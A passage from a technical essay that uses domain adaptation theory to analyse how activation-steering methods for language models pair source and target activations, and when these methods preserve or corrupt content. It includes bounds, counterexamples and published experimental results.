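This holds for every classifier, however complex. One that always answers 1 gets half the inputs in each domain wrong. One that answers 1 only for values above ½ gets every source input right and every target input wrong. The learner is trained to reduce source error, but each reduction adds the same amount to the target error, which is the error that matters for the task.

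The Ben-David bound still holds. To see how, let $\mathcal{H}$ be the classifiers that answer 1 on a single interval, a class that contains the perfect classifier, and compare the terms for the best classifier before alignment with those for the one that fits the source perfectly afterwards:

| | Source error | Divergence D | Best joint error λ* | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
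| Before alignment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After alignment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Alignment did not change the bound, because the divergence fell from 1 to 0 while $\lambda^*$ rose from 0 to 1. A learner without target labels can measure only the source error and the divergence, and g is perfect on both.

Even before alignment, a learner with only source labels could just as easily have failed by choosing the rule "answer 1 above −½", which is perfect on the source and wrong on half of the target. But a classifier that was perfect on both domains did exist, and alignment made one impossible.

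The failure comes from the choice of g, because a different g matches the two domains correctly. Suppose g still adds 1 to the source inputs but sends each target input x to 2 − x. The target set is again uniform on (0, 1), but now its labels are 1 above ½, like those of the source, so one classifier can label every input in both domains correctly. On the target, the two versions of g differ by the reflection z → 1 − z, which preserves the uniform distribution. This is the order-reversing ambiguity of one-dimensional matching again. Choosing the map that moves points less would select the wrong g, since subtracting 1 moves the target points by an average squared distance of 1, while the correct reflection moves them by 4/3.

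In *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2025) use information theory to prove that low source error and matched distributions together keep the source features informative about the label, but don't do the same for the target features. They propose an additional loss term for the target, which could help when alignment mixes the target classes. A term that only made the target features informative would not fix the counterexample, because the position z already determines the target label there. The classifier fails because it learned the opposite rule from the source.

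### A bound with the disagreement in it

After alignment, the same feature value goes with different labels in the two domains. Below, conditional shift means this kind of change in the label given the features. Zhao and colleagues use the term for a change in the features given the label. The two definitions are equivalent here by Bayes' rule, because the features have the same distribution in both domains and the labels occur in the same proportions. One rule labelled the original inputs correctly in both domains, so they had no conditional shift in the first sense, and g introduced it.

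Zhao and colleagues proposed a different upper bound that makes this shift explicit:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{tgt}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{src}}(h) + \tilde{D} + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}|f_{\text{src}} - f_{\text{tgt}}|,\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}|f_{\text{src}} - f_{\text{tgt}}|\big\}.$$

Here $\tilde{D}$ is a divergence much like D. The last term is the rate at which the two labelling rules disagree on source inputs or on target inputs, whichever is smaller. In the aligned example, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1.

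Unlike $\lambda^*$, the last term doesn't depend on which classifiers the learner can use, so a high value always means that the domains' labeling rules differ. The learner still can't compute it without target labels. It can also be ambiguous when the domains don't overlap, because it depends on how each rule labels the other domain's inputs. In the example, the term before alignment is ½ if each threshold rule continues past its own domain, but 0 if the perfect interval classifier serves as the rule for both.

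Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for any class of classifiers, but it can fail for a very small class that doesn't contain the labelling rules. Suppose the only available classifier always outputs 0, every source label is 0, every target label is 1, and one common rule produces both. Then all three terms are zero, but the target error is 1. The proof is valid if the class includes the labelling rules.

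The same paper gives a lower bound on joint error for domains whose labels occur in different proportions. In this counterexample, both domains are half 0s and half 1s, so the bound is zero. The failure therefore comes entirely from how the alignment pairs inputs across the two domains.

### Why a better algorithm can't fix this

One might hope that a cleverer method could use the unlabelled target data to avoid such mistakes. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that people commonly make:

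- Similar inputs: the unlabelled distributions are close, in the sense that D is small.
- A good shared classifier: $\lambda^*$ is small.
- Covariate shift: only the inputs change between domains, so any given input has the same label probabilities in both.

The original bound shows that similar inputs and a good shared classifier are together enough for domain adaptation. The new theorems show that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition. This holds for every algorithm trained on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and for samples of any size.

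A counterexample on a fine, evenly spaced grid shows that similar inputs and covariate shift are not enough for adaptation to succeed. The source is uniform on the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target is uniform on the even-numbered points. Any interval contains nearly the same share of both, so D is small for simple classifiers such as thresholds. Covariate shift holds automatically because no point belongs to both domains. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and the learner would receive exactly the same data either way. Whatever classifier it produces, its target errors in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. For any learner, then, one of these labellings gives a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½.

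The other theorem shows that a good shared classifier and covariate shift together aren't enough either. Suppose the source is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, with label 1 everywhere except between 0.97 and 0.99, where the label is 0. The target lies entirely between 0.99 and 1, and there the two domains again occupy alternate points of a fine grid. The available classifiers predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. If all target labels are 1, always predicting 1 misclassifies about 2 per cent of the source and none of the target. If they are all 0, switching to 0 at 0.97 misclassifies about 1 per cent of the source and none of the target. A good shared classifier exists in both cases, but the learner can't tell which case it is in.

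Ben-David and colleagues use a similar pair of tasks to test reweighting, another standard method, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. With enough data, reweighting cuts the target error from 1 to 0 in one task and raises it from 0 to 1 in the other, although the learner again receives the same data in both.

These constructions work because covariate shift is a weak assumption when the same input never occurs twice, as is normally the case for high-dimensional data, including activations. If no source point coincides with a target point, any labelling of the target is compatible with any labelling of the source, unless one also assumes that nearby points tend to have the same label.

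In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David and Urner showed that even under much stronger assumptions, the amount of data a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But they found settings in which most of that data can be unlabelled target examples, so unlabelled data provably helps. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a more recent approach, testable learning, in which the learner either returns a classifier with low target error or rejects the target sample.

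### Lost information and missing support

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, found the same weakness independently. In their example, the inputs are points in a square centred on the origin, and the label is 1 if the second coordinate is positive. Source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the square, and target points fill the other two. The representation is limited to one coordinate.

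Each coordinate has the same uniform distribution in both domains, so a representation that keeps only one of them is perfectly aligned. Either one also allows zero source error, because in the source quarters the second coordinate is positive exactly when the first is negative. On the target, the classifier that uses the second coordinate is always right and the one that uses the first is always wrong, yet the training objective is zero for both. This happens even though a perfectly aligned and perfectly predictive representation exists, which is about as favourable an assumption as one could make.

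Their paper also explains why $\lambda^*$ can rise during training. Any classifier that works on g(x) also works on x, by applying g first, so a representation can remove classifiers but can't add any. Removing them can lower the divergence or leave it unchanged, and can raise the lowest joint error or leave it unchanged. We therefore can't infer the sum of the two terms after g from their sum for the original inputs.

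g loses information when it sends several inputs to the same z. The probability of a label at z is then an average over those inputs, weighted by how common each is. The weights differ between domains, so the average can differ too, even if every individual input has the same label in both. Only an invertible g rules this out in general. Johansson and colleagues give a bound with three terms: a reweighted source error, a penalty for regions where target inputs are common but source inputs are rare, and the extra information about target labels that g destroys. The learner can estimate the first two terms but not the third.

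In the counterexample of Zhao and colleagues, those terms are 0, 0 and 1. The map g only shifts points, so it loses no information within either domain. But it sends both −0.3 and 1.7 to 0.7, which removes the information about which domain the point came from, and the later classifier needs that information to choose the right label. A map can thus be invertible on the source set and still cause this loss by moving source points on top of target points with different labels.

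The penalty in their bound depends on support, the region where a distribution has any probability. Given covariate shift and enough data, a learner can find the right labels if the source covers the whole target region, even if the distributions differ. If part of the target region contains no source points, no learner trained only on source data can guarantee correct labels there. Standard measures of distance between distributions don't distinguish these situations. Johansson and colleagues give two pairs of domains where the source covers the target only in the first pair, yet the second pair is closer under a widely used measure.

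In their experiments with DANN, they used handwritten digits as the source and removed more and more digit classes from the target set. The target error rose steadily, although the source still covered every remaining target digit. They then trained a new classifier on the learned representation with target labels, and it did almost as well as a network trained fully on the target. The features had kept most of the information about the digits, but the classifier learned from the source couldn't use it correctly. Retraining a classifier on the altered features would therefore have hidden most of the damage.

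### From a shared classifier to a steering map

In steering, the model's frozen later layers serve as the classifier. They handle ordinary target activations as well as they normally do, so the target set takes the place of the labelled domain, and the changed source activations take the place of the new one. For any yes-or-no part of the content, such as whether a reviewer liked the film, the Ben-David bound becomes

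$$\text{error on changed source} \le \text{error on target} + D + \lambda^*.$$

An exact matching map makes D zero, but $\lambda^*$ depends on where the map sends each source activation. In the film-review example, $\lambda^*$ is 0 under the intended map T. Under the flipping map F, each target position holds polite reviews expressing one opinion and changed reviews expressing the opposite one. Every classifier therefore misclassifies half of the combined points, so $\lambda^*$ is 1.

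The example from Zhao and colleagues also shows how steering can fail. Suppose a model's later layers compute the perfect classifier, which outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere. The source mean is −½ and the target mean is 3/2, so difference-of-means steering adds 2 to every source activation. This reproduces the target distribution exactly. But −0.8, with label 0, moves to 1.2, where the later layers output 1, and −0.2, with label 1, moves to 1.8, where they output 0. Steering makes the model misclassify every source input, all of which it previously classified correctly. The map x → 1 − x also reproduces the target distribution exactly, but it preserves every label.

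A low joint error shows only that the map preserved one label. In a set of biographies, a map could preserve every person's profession and still send each nurse's activation to where a different nurse's belongs. Classification error can therefore reveal a wrong pairing, but it can't confirm that the map matched each input to its counterpart.

The impossibility theorems also assume that the learner has no labels from one of the two domains. People who steer language models often have labels from both. For example, the biographies that Singh and colleagues used came with professions for both men and women. With such labels, checking a handful of inputs would reveal a reversal as complete as the one in the counterexample.

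Most importantly, these are worst-case results. The proofs use labels chosen to make the learner fail, and there is no reason to expect real data to be labeled that way. The same network produces both sets of activations, so it may well represent content similarly for rude and polite reviews. If it does, a simple map may preserve that content, just as DANN often improved accuracy without any guarantee that it would. But whether the network represents content similarly depends on the particular network, and comparing the two distributions doesn't test it.

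## Which map a steering method picks

The counterexamples from domain adaptation show that a matching map can go badly wrong, but each steering method uses a rule that picks out a particular map for any two sets of activations. If the sets have no pairs or content labels, the rule can't use content to choose the map, so whether each input keeps its content depends on the rule's other criteria. The methods below range from matching a single average to matching whole distributions, and nearly all of them favour maps that move activations a short distance.

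In the formulas, h is an activation, and $m_s$ and $m_t$ are the means of the source and target sets.

### Adding the difference of means

The simplest method adds the same vector to every activation:

$$T(h) = h + (m_t - m_s).$$

This matches the means and nothing else. Singh and colleagues proved that, of all affine maps that equalise the means, it changes the activations the least, measured by average squared distance. A short argument shows why, and it covers maps that aren't affine as well. Let d(h) = T(h) − h be the displacement of h. Any map that matches the means has the average displacement $m_t - m_s$, and

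$$\mathbb{E}\lVert d(h)\rVert^2 = \lVert m_t - m_s\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert d(h) - (m_t - m_s)\rVert^2.$$

All these maps share the term $\lVert m_t - m_s\rVert^2$. The remaining term is zero only if every activation moves by the same vector.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues show that most earlier steering methods amount to a shift of this kind. The methods differ in how they compute the vector and where in the network they add it. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), one of the best known, multiplies the difference of means by a strength the user chooses, so at most strengths it doesn't even match the means.

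If the target set is a shifted copy of the source set, as with two Gaussians with equal covariances, the shift matches the whole distribution and is also the optimal-transport map. It pairs each activation with the target point in the same position relative to its own set's mean.

A constant shift helps to preserve content because it can't change which of two inputs gets the higher score when a later layer computes a linear score w·h for some feature. The shift adds the same amount, w·($m_t - m_s$), to every input's score, although this can still push inputs across a decision threshold.

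### Matching covariances as well

The second map of Singh and colleagues is

$$T(h) = m_t + W^\star(h - m_s),$$

where $W^\star$ is the least-movement matrix given earlier. They call the map MiMiC, short for Minimally Modified Counterfactuals. If both sets are Gaussian, it is the optimal-transport map between them.

When both sets vary along the same perpendicular axes, W\* stretches or shrinks each axis by the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's. It therefore pairs each input with a target point by relative position, so an input one standard deviation above the source mean on some axis ends up one standard deviation above the target mean on that axis. In general, W\* is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so it can turn an activation's deviation from the mean by almost 90 degrees, but never by 90 or more.

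### One coordinate at a time

A covariance matrix for thousands of coordinates takes many examples to estimate, and 32 sentences can't give one of full rank. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting each coordinate separately. Optimal transport is easy in one dimension: sort both sets of values and pair them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and the highest with the highest. Their method, Linear-AcT, fits a line T(a) = ωa + β through these pairs. If $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(n)}$ are the sorted source values, $b_{(1)} \le \dots \le b_{(n)}$ the sorted target values, and $m_a$ and $m_b$ their means, least squares gives

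$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)(b_{(i)} - m_b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega\, m_a.$$

The published definition mistakenly has the squared target deviations in the denominator. If the source values are −1, 0 and 1 and the target values are −2, 0 and 2, the line through the pairs has slope 2. The formula above gives 4/2 = 2, but the published one gives 4/8 = ½.

The slope also equals $r\sigma_b/\sigma_a$, where the σ's are the standard deviations and r is the correlation between the two sorted lists. Linear-AcT therefore matches the mean of each coordinate exactly, but gives a standard deviation r times the target's, which is slightly too small unless the source and target distributions have the same shape.

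The method pairs toxic and harmless activation values by rank, separately for each coordinate. A toxic sentence may rank fifth in one coordinate and twentieth in the next, and so be paired with values from two unrelated harmless sentences. Its changed activation may then combine values that never occur together in the target set.

Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, keep the pairing by rank but give more weight to target examples that strongly express the desired concept. They find these examples with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if training had given one example more weight. The weights can change which values are paired. For example, if two source values have weight ½ each and two target values, in increasing order, have weights 0.9 and 0.1, the lower source value goes entirely to the lower target value. The upper source value sends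 0.4 of its ½ to the lower target value and 0.1 to the upper one. With equal target weights, it would have gone entirely to the upper target value, even though the source sentence is the same in both cases.

Fitting coordinates separately also misses how they vary together. Suppose both sets are two-dimensional Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1 in each coordinate, but the coordinates have correlation +0.8 in the source and −0.8 in the target. Each coordinate already has the right distribution, so Linear-AcT finds slope 1 and intercept 0 and changes nothing. A classifier can still tell the sets apart about 80 per cent of the time by checking whether the two coordinates have the same sign.

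The mean-and-covariance map does match these two distributions, with

$$W^\star = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It sends (1, ½) to (1, −½), which reverses the second coordinate. If the later layers use the sign of that coordinate to determine whether a reviewer liked a film, this map changes the opinion in about 30 per cent of reviews. A third option, reversing the second coordinate everywhere, matches the distributions as well:

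| Map | Matches the distributions | Average squared distance | Inputs whose second coordinate changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (Linear-AcT) | no | 0 | 0% |
| W\* | yes | 1.6 | 30% |
| Reverse the second coordinate | yes | 4 | 100% |

The right choice among these maps depends on how the later layers use the second coordinate in target activations. If they use it the same way in source activations, only the map that does not match the distributions preserves every opinion.

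### Training all layers together

A map at one layer changes what every later layer receives. Linear-AcT takes account of this by fitting the layers in order, running the model again with the earlier maps in place each time. LinEAS, the method that Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues introduced, trains all the maps at once. At layer ℓ it uses

$$T_\ell(z) = \omega_\ell \odot z + b_\ell,$$

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Training minimises

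$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u^{\ell j}_{(i)} - v^{\ell j}_{(i)}\big)^2 + \gamma\,\mathcal{R}(\omega, b).$$

The $u$'s are the sorted values of coordinate j at layer ℓ when source prompts run through the model with all maps in place. The $v$'s are the sorted values of the same coordinate when target prompts run through the unmodified model. The penalty $\mathcal{R}$ pulls every slope towards 1 and every intercept towards 0, the values at which a map leaves activations unchanged.

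LinEAS compares coordinates separately, but the frozen layers mix them, so it can detect some mismatches that Linear-AcT misses. In the example with correlations +0.8 and −0.8, a unit in the next layer that adds the two coordinates has variance 3.6 for the source and 0.4 for the target. The loss at that layer is therefore large, and one way to reduce it is to give the second coordinate a slope of −1.

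The data constrain the pairing less here than in Linear-AcT, whose slopes can't be negative. Training sorts the values after the maps have changed them, so if a coordinate's distribution is symmetric, a negative slope fits it as well as the corresponding positive one. In their main toxicity experiments, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues set γ to 0, so the loss has no term for movement. The starting point and the number of training steps may then affect which map the method finds. With Qwen-7B, 100 steps had only a mild effect on toxicity, while 10,000 steps gradually made the model less capable.

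### Transporting whole vectors

Recent methods drop the restriction to separate coordinates. Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, steer models that control robots, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. To make a robot slower, they collected activations behind its fastest movements as the source set and activations behind its slowest ones as the target set. They then computed an optimal-transport coupling between whole activation vectors, with squared distance as the cost. A new activation h usually isn't among the stored ones, so the method finds the nearest stored source point P(h), looks up where the coupling sends it, and mixes the result with the original:

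$$h' = (1 - \alpha)\,h + \alpha\,T(P(h)).$$

With α = 1 this reaches the target set, but Khayatan and colleagues found that full transport often made the robot fail its task, possibly because the formula gives all activations with the same nearest stored point the same image, which removes the differences between them. With α = ½, the default, half of each difference remains. The changed activations then no longer follow the target distribution, so part of the method's success comes from not matching that distribution. On a set of longer tasks, slowing the robot at this setting reduced the success rate from 96 to 90 per cent.

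Simple shifts worked poorly in the same models. A linear classifier could separate fast from slow activations almost perfectly at some layers, but the two sets had different shapes, so no shift could make them coincide. Attempts to raise the speed and attempts to lower it sometimes changed it in the same direction.

Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, wanted models to solve problems in fewer words. Their method, FlowSteer, moves activations from verbose reasoning towards those from concise reasoning. It draws a source point $x_0$ and a target point $x_1$ from some coupling, connects them by the line $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and trains a network v to predict the direction of travel:

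$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2.$$

In practice, they use a variant of this loss that limits the effect of outliers. To steer an activation, the method starts at that activation and follows v from t = 0 to t = 1. With perfect training, the end points follow the target distribution exactly, whichever coupling supplied the pairs. The coupling only affects the route each activation takes, and therefore where it ends up. Li and colleagues use optimal transport within each training batch to pair points that lie close together.

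Some of these moves were too short to change the style. Where the two sets nearly overlap, partners were so close that v was almost zero, and activations hardly moved. They stayed near their original content but also kept their verbose style. Li and colleagues therefore added a push towards regions where target activations are common and source activations rare. This push raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 13.3 to 33.3 per cent.

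They also measured how close the changed activations came to the target, using maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between samples. In the same model, a constant shift reduced the distance from 565 to 386, and FlowSteer reduced it to 98. But the shift raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 44.2 to 56.5 per cent, and FlowSteer raised it only slightly further, to 58.0. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the shift raised accuracy only from 81.4 to 82.4 per cent, while FlowSteer raised it to 87.1. A closer match went with higher accuracy, but the size of the accuracy gain can't be reliably predicted from how much closer the match became.

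### The preference for near partners

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, resolve the ambiguity of matching by choosing the coupling closest to random diffusion on a sphere, which again gives more weight to pairs that are near each other. The other methods resolve it in similar ways:

| Method | What it matches | What chooses the partner |
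|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | means | same position relative to the mean |
| MiMiC | means and covariances | least movement among affine maps |
| Linear-AcT | each coordinate's mean and, nearly, its spread | rank in each coordinate |
| LinEAS | each coordinate's distribution, at all layers, as far as a line allows | training, with an optional penalty on change |
| DiMaS | joint distribution, then part of the way back | least movement, then the nearest stored point |
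| FlowSteer | joint distribution, apart from the added push | least movement within a batch |

Dixon and colleagues describe the aim of steering as moving activations towards a concept while barely disturbing those that matter for unrelated reasoning. They then formalise this aim as optimal transport, which picks the map that moves activations least overall. Nearly all these methods assume that this map is the right one.

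A comparison of two pairs shows what the assumption rules out. Let x and x′ be source points with partners y and y′. Multiplying out the squares shows that keeping these partners costs no more than swapping them exactly when

$$(x - x')\cdot(y - y') \ge 0.$$

The difference between two inputs therefore never turns by more than 90 degrees. Optimal transport with squared distance guarantees this for any two pairs in the coupling. The difference of means, MiMiC and Linear-AcT guarantee it for any two inputs, whatever data they are fitted to. LinEAS guarantees it only if all its slopes are positive.

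In the film-review example, a favourable and an unfavourable rude review differ by (0, 2). If the network represents opinions the same way in polite reviews, the polite counterparts also differ by (0, 2), and the product is 4. If the style coordinate also varies slightly at random, so that every formula is defined, the difference of means, MiMiC, Linear-AcT and optimal transport all return the intended map T. LinEAS, however, gives both T and the flipping map F a loss of zero at that layer.

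The later layers of the network imagined earlier read content with the opposite sign when a review is polite, so the counterparts differ by (0, −2). The product is then −4, so no map that satisfies the inequality, including T, can be correct.

The direction of the content signal matters more than its size. Suppose the counterpart of (0, c) is (3, kc) for some number k. The squared distance is 9 + (1 − k)² for the correct pairing and 9 + (1 + k)² for the reversed one. Optimal transport therefore picks the correct pairing for every positive k, whether 0.1 or 10, and the reversed one for every negative k.

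Finer distinctions leave less room for error. Suppose n equally common topics are evenly spaced around a circle in the source set, and the target set is the same circle turned by some angle. The pairing that moves activations least overall is correct only if the angle is less than 180/n degrees. That limit is 90 degrees for two topics but about 6 degrees for 28, the number of professions in the biographies used by Singh and colleagues. Real activation spaces have many more dimensions, so topics can be further apart. Still, a pairing can easily preserve a broad distinction, such as favourable against unfavourable, while confusing nurses with surgeons.

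The pairing with the smallest total squared distance also depends on the units. Li and colleagues found that a few coordinates had values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A coordinate with values a hundred times larger contributes ten thousand times as much to a squared distance, so such coordinates can determine the pairing even if they carry no content of interest. Li and colleagues rescale every coordinate before fitting. In any method that compares whole vectors, rescaling can change which activations are paired, although it doesn't change what the inputs mean. Linear-AcT avoids this particular problem because it pairs values by their rank within each coordinate, and ranks don't depend on units.

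### What the experiments measured

In 2024, Singh and colleagues tested their two maps on the biographies, training a linear classifier to predict professions after the change. The bias gap compares how often the classifier recognises a profession for men and for women, combined over all professions as a root mean square. Each cell gives the gap, followed by the classifier's overall accuracy:

| Model | No change | Difference of means | Means and covariances |
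|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155, 79.9% | 0.141, 79.7% | 0.093, 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168, 67.6% | 0.094, 67.0% | 0.070, 66.0% |
| Llama2-7b | 0.143, 78.6% | 0.139, 79.7% | 0.085, 78.3% |

Matching covariances reduced the gap the most in all three models and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. For tweets in two dialects of English, the two maps reduced bias about equally. The accuracy is evidence that the map largely preserved content, because one classifier had to handle both the changed men's biographies and the unchanged women's. If the map had moved most male nurses' biographies to where surgeons' biographies belong, no single rule could have labelled both groups correctly. But the test can't detect swaps within a profession, or between rare professions that hardly affect the average, and a classifier trained after the change doesn't show how the model's own later layers would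 respond to it.

In the toxicity experiment, the maps changed the activation in the last hidden layer of GPT-2 large at each step of generation if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. The researchers generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. The average toxicity score of the worst continuation fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with the difference of means and to 0.29 when the map also matched covariances. Perplexity, a check on fluency that measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7, respectively. Several methods that need extra training or more computation during generation reduced toxicity further, the best of them to 0.21. Singh and colleagues suspect that their maps did less well because they were fitted to activations from the ends of sentences but applied at every word.

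LinEAS achieved larger reductions in 2025, with only 32 sentences on each side. In Gemma2-2B, the share of continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic fell from 4.0 to 0.7 per cent, and on a harder set of prompts it fell from 13.4 to 4.0 per cent. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 14.8 to 15.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, fell from 53.0 to 52.2 per cent, and it did not fall by a full point in any of the four models.

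These figures show that the model still worked, but the flipping map F could produce equally good figures, since its polite reviews would also be fluent. Tests on exam questions and encyclopedia articles don't show what the map did to the content of toxic comments. The average displacement doesn't show this either, because it equals the difference of means however the points are paired. Makarov proves the same for the clusters in clustered transport.

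Some benchmarks do depend on the content of each input. In their 2026 comparison, Dalili and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and rated the answers for truth and for informativeness. A model that declines to comment is truthful but uninformative. Each cell gives the percentage of truthful answers, then the percentage of informative ones:

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | MiMiC | Linear-AcT |
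|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 32.1, 96.5 | 42.0, 95.4 | 43.3, 88.3 | 44.3, 95.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.7, 94.8 | 74.7, 88.2 | 50.2, 91.2 | 48.4, 94.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 45.1, 97.6 | 68.1, 92.6 | 60.1, 92.0 | 53.1, 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3, 86.4 | 81.2, 86.4 | 82.9, 79.0 | 79.8, 87.0 |

All three methods made all four models more truthful. Linear-AcT kept informativeness within 1.5 points of the unsteered model, while MiMiC, which also matches how coordinates vary together, reduced it by 3.6 to 8.2 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, MiMiC's combined score for truth and informativeness fell below that of the unsteered model. Matching more of the distribution did not preserve the content here, though errors in estimating the covariances could also explain the loss. When Dalili and colleagues applied methods fitted on TruthfulQA to other tasks, several substantially reduced accuracy in mathematics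 or on MMLU.

The same affine map did much better at editing facts. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) used it to change a model's answers to factual questions, such as who the US president is. The source activations came from many paraphrases of a prompt, and the target activations came from the same paraphrases with added text that made the model give the new answer. Each source activation therefore had a matching target, but *SAKE* fitted the map using only the means and covariances. With this map, GPT2-XL gave the new answer to 84.9 per cent of new paraphrases, compared with 35.5 per cent for the difference of means.

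However, all paraphrases of a prompt have the same correct answer, so a map could confuse two of them without affecting the score. Questions about consequences of the edit, such as who the president's son is, have different answers, which makes them a stricter test. On one group of these two-step questions, the map scored 50.0 per cent in GPT2-XL, against 47.9 for the difference of means. In Llama 2-7b the scores were 44.3 and 20.8 per cent. The map may have matched some inputs to the wrong counterparts, but that is only one possible reason for the lower scores. Two-step questions are harder for any editing method, and the researchers found inconsistencies in the dataset.

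### The case for short moves

The best defence of least-movement methods is that an activation that hardly moves probably keeps most of its meaning. If the average squared distance that activations move is M², then at most a share M²/r² of them can move by r or more. Suppose that what the later layers compute about an input's content stays the same when its activation moves by less than r. Then the result can change for at most that share of inputs, and least-movement methods make this bound as low as matching the distributions allows.

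The bound is often too weak to be useful, because matching the means already requires M to be at least the distance between them. In the film-review example M² is 9, so the bound gives no information unless r is greater than 3. The map T preserves content there because it moves activations only along the style coordinate, which the later layers do not use to determine the opinion. A network may well keep style and content in separate directions and use the same content directions for both sets, in which case even a long move can be harmless.

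Some evidence supports the defence for individual inputs. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues used LinEAS to change the style of generated images, for instance to watercolour, and compared each changed image with its original. They also asked ten people which of three methods best combined the prompt and the style while staying faithful to the original image, and these people chose LinEAS in 63 per cent of comparisons. In the language model Qwen-7B, the researchers strengthened the penalty on change until the maps altered only about 1 per cent of the activations. Toxicity stayed about as low as before, and perplexity and exam accuracy improved.

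Movement at each layer can also add up across the network. When the same researchers applied CAA to every layer of DeepSeek-7B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.3 to 0.07 per cent. But perplexity rose from 8.5 to over 1,000, and accuracy on MMLU's four-choice questions fell from 48 to 23 per cent, about the same as guessing. With CAA at the middle layer alone, perplexity stayed at 8.7 and accuracy at 45 per cent, but toxicity did not fall.

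## When the two sets contain different mixes of content

So far, half the film reviews in each set have been favourable. Real collections are rarely so balanced. For example, most of the polite reviews may come from people who liked the film, while the rude ones are more evenly split. A map that matches the two distributions exactly then has to change the content of some inputs, even if it moves them as little as possible and the network separates style from content cleanly.

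### Counting the inputs that must change

Suppose 50 per cent of the rude source reviews are favourable, but 90 per cent of the polite target reviews are. If the changed source activations match the target distribution exactly, 90 per cent of them lie where favourable polite reviews lie. Only 50 per cent started out favourable, so at least 40 per cent of all source reviews have changed from unfavourable to favourable.

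The same count works for any number of kinds of content. Let $a_k$ be the share of kind k in the source set and $b_k$ its share in the target set. The inputs that start as kind k and also end as kind k can't make up more than $a_k$ of the total, or more than $b_k$. The share of inputs that keep their content is therefore at most

$$\sum_k \min(a_k, b_k) = 1 - \tfrac12 \sum_k |a_k - b_k|.$$

The quantity subtracted from 1 is the total variation distance between the two mixes. With two kinds of content, this distance is the difference in the share of either one. If three topics make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the source and 30%, 30% and 40% of the target, the distance is 0.2, so every exact matching map changes the topic of at least a fifth of the inputs.

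A version for classifiers needs no assumption about where each kind of content lies. Let a and b now be the shares of class 1 in the two sets, and let h be any classifier. If the two sets of activations have the same distribution, h predicts class 1 equally often in both. Call that share r. Only wrong predictions can make the predicted share differ from the true one, so h has an error rate of at least |r − a| on the source and at least |r − b| on the target. Adding the two gives

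$$\varepsilon_{\text{src}}(h) + \varepsilon_{\text{tgt}}(h) \ \ge\ |r - a| + |r - b| \ \ge\ |a - b|.$$

For the reviews, the joint error is at least 0.4. If the match is imperfect and the predicted shares differ by δ, the bound drops to |a − b| − δ.

In steering, nearly all of this error occurs on the inputs being steered. If the frozen later layers classify every ordinary target activation correctly, they must misclassify at least 40 per cent of the source reviews whose activations were changed.

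In the earlier counterexample with reversed labels, a different matching map would have preserved every label. Here, every exact matching map fails.

### The Jensen–Shannon bound

Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same kind for domain adaptation with two classes. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average. For two label distributions P and Q with average M, it equals

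$$D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q) = H(M) - \tfrac12 H(P) - \tfrac12 H(Q),$$

where H is the entropy in bits. It runs from 0 for equal distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Its square root, $d_{\text{JS}}$, is a proper distance, so a direct route is never longer than a detour. Write $d_{\text{labels}}$ for this distance between the true label distributions of the two domains and $d_{\text{features}}$ for the distance between their feature distributions. Whenever $d_{\text{labels}}$ is at least $d_{\text{features}}$,

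$$\varepsilon_{\text{src}}(h) + \varepsilon_{\text{tgt}}(h) \ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\big(d_{\text{labels}} - d_{\text{features}}\big)^2.$$

The proof follows a path from the true source labels to the predicted source labels, then to the predicted target labels, then to the true target labels. The first and last steps are at most the square roots of the two error rates. The middle step is at most $d_{\text{features}}$, because applying a classifier can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. With perfect alignment the middle step vanishes, which leaves

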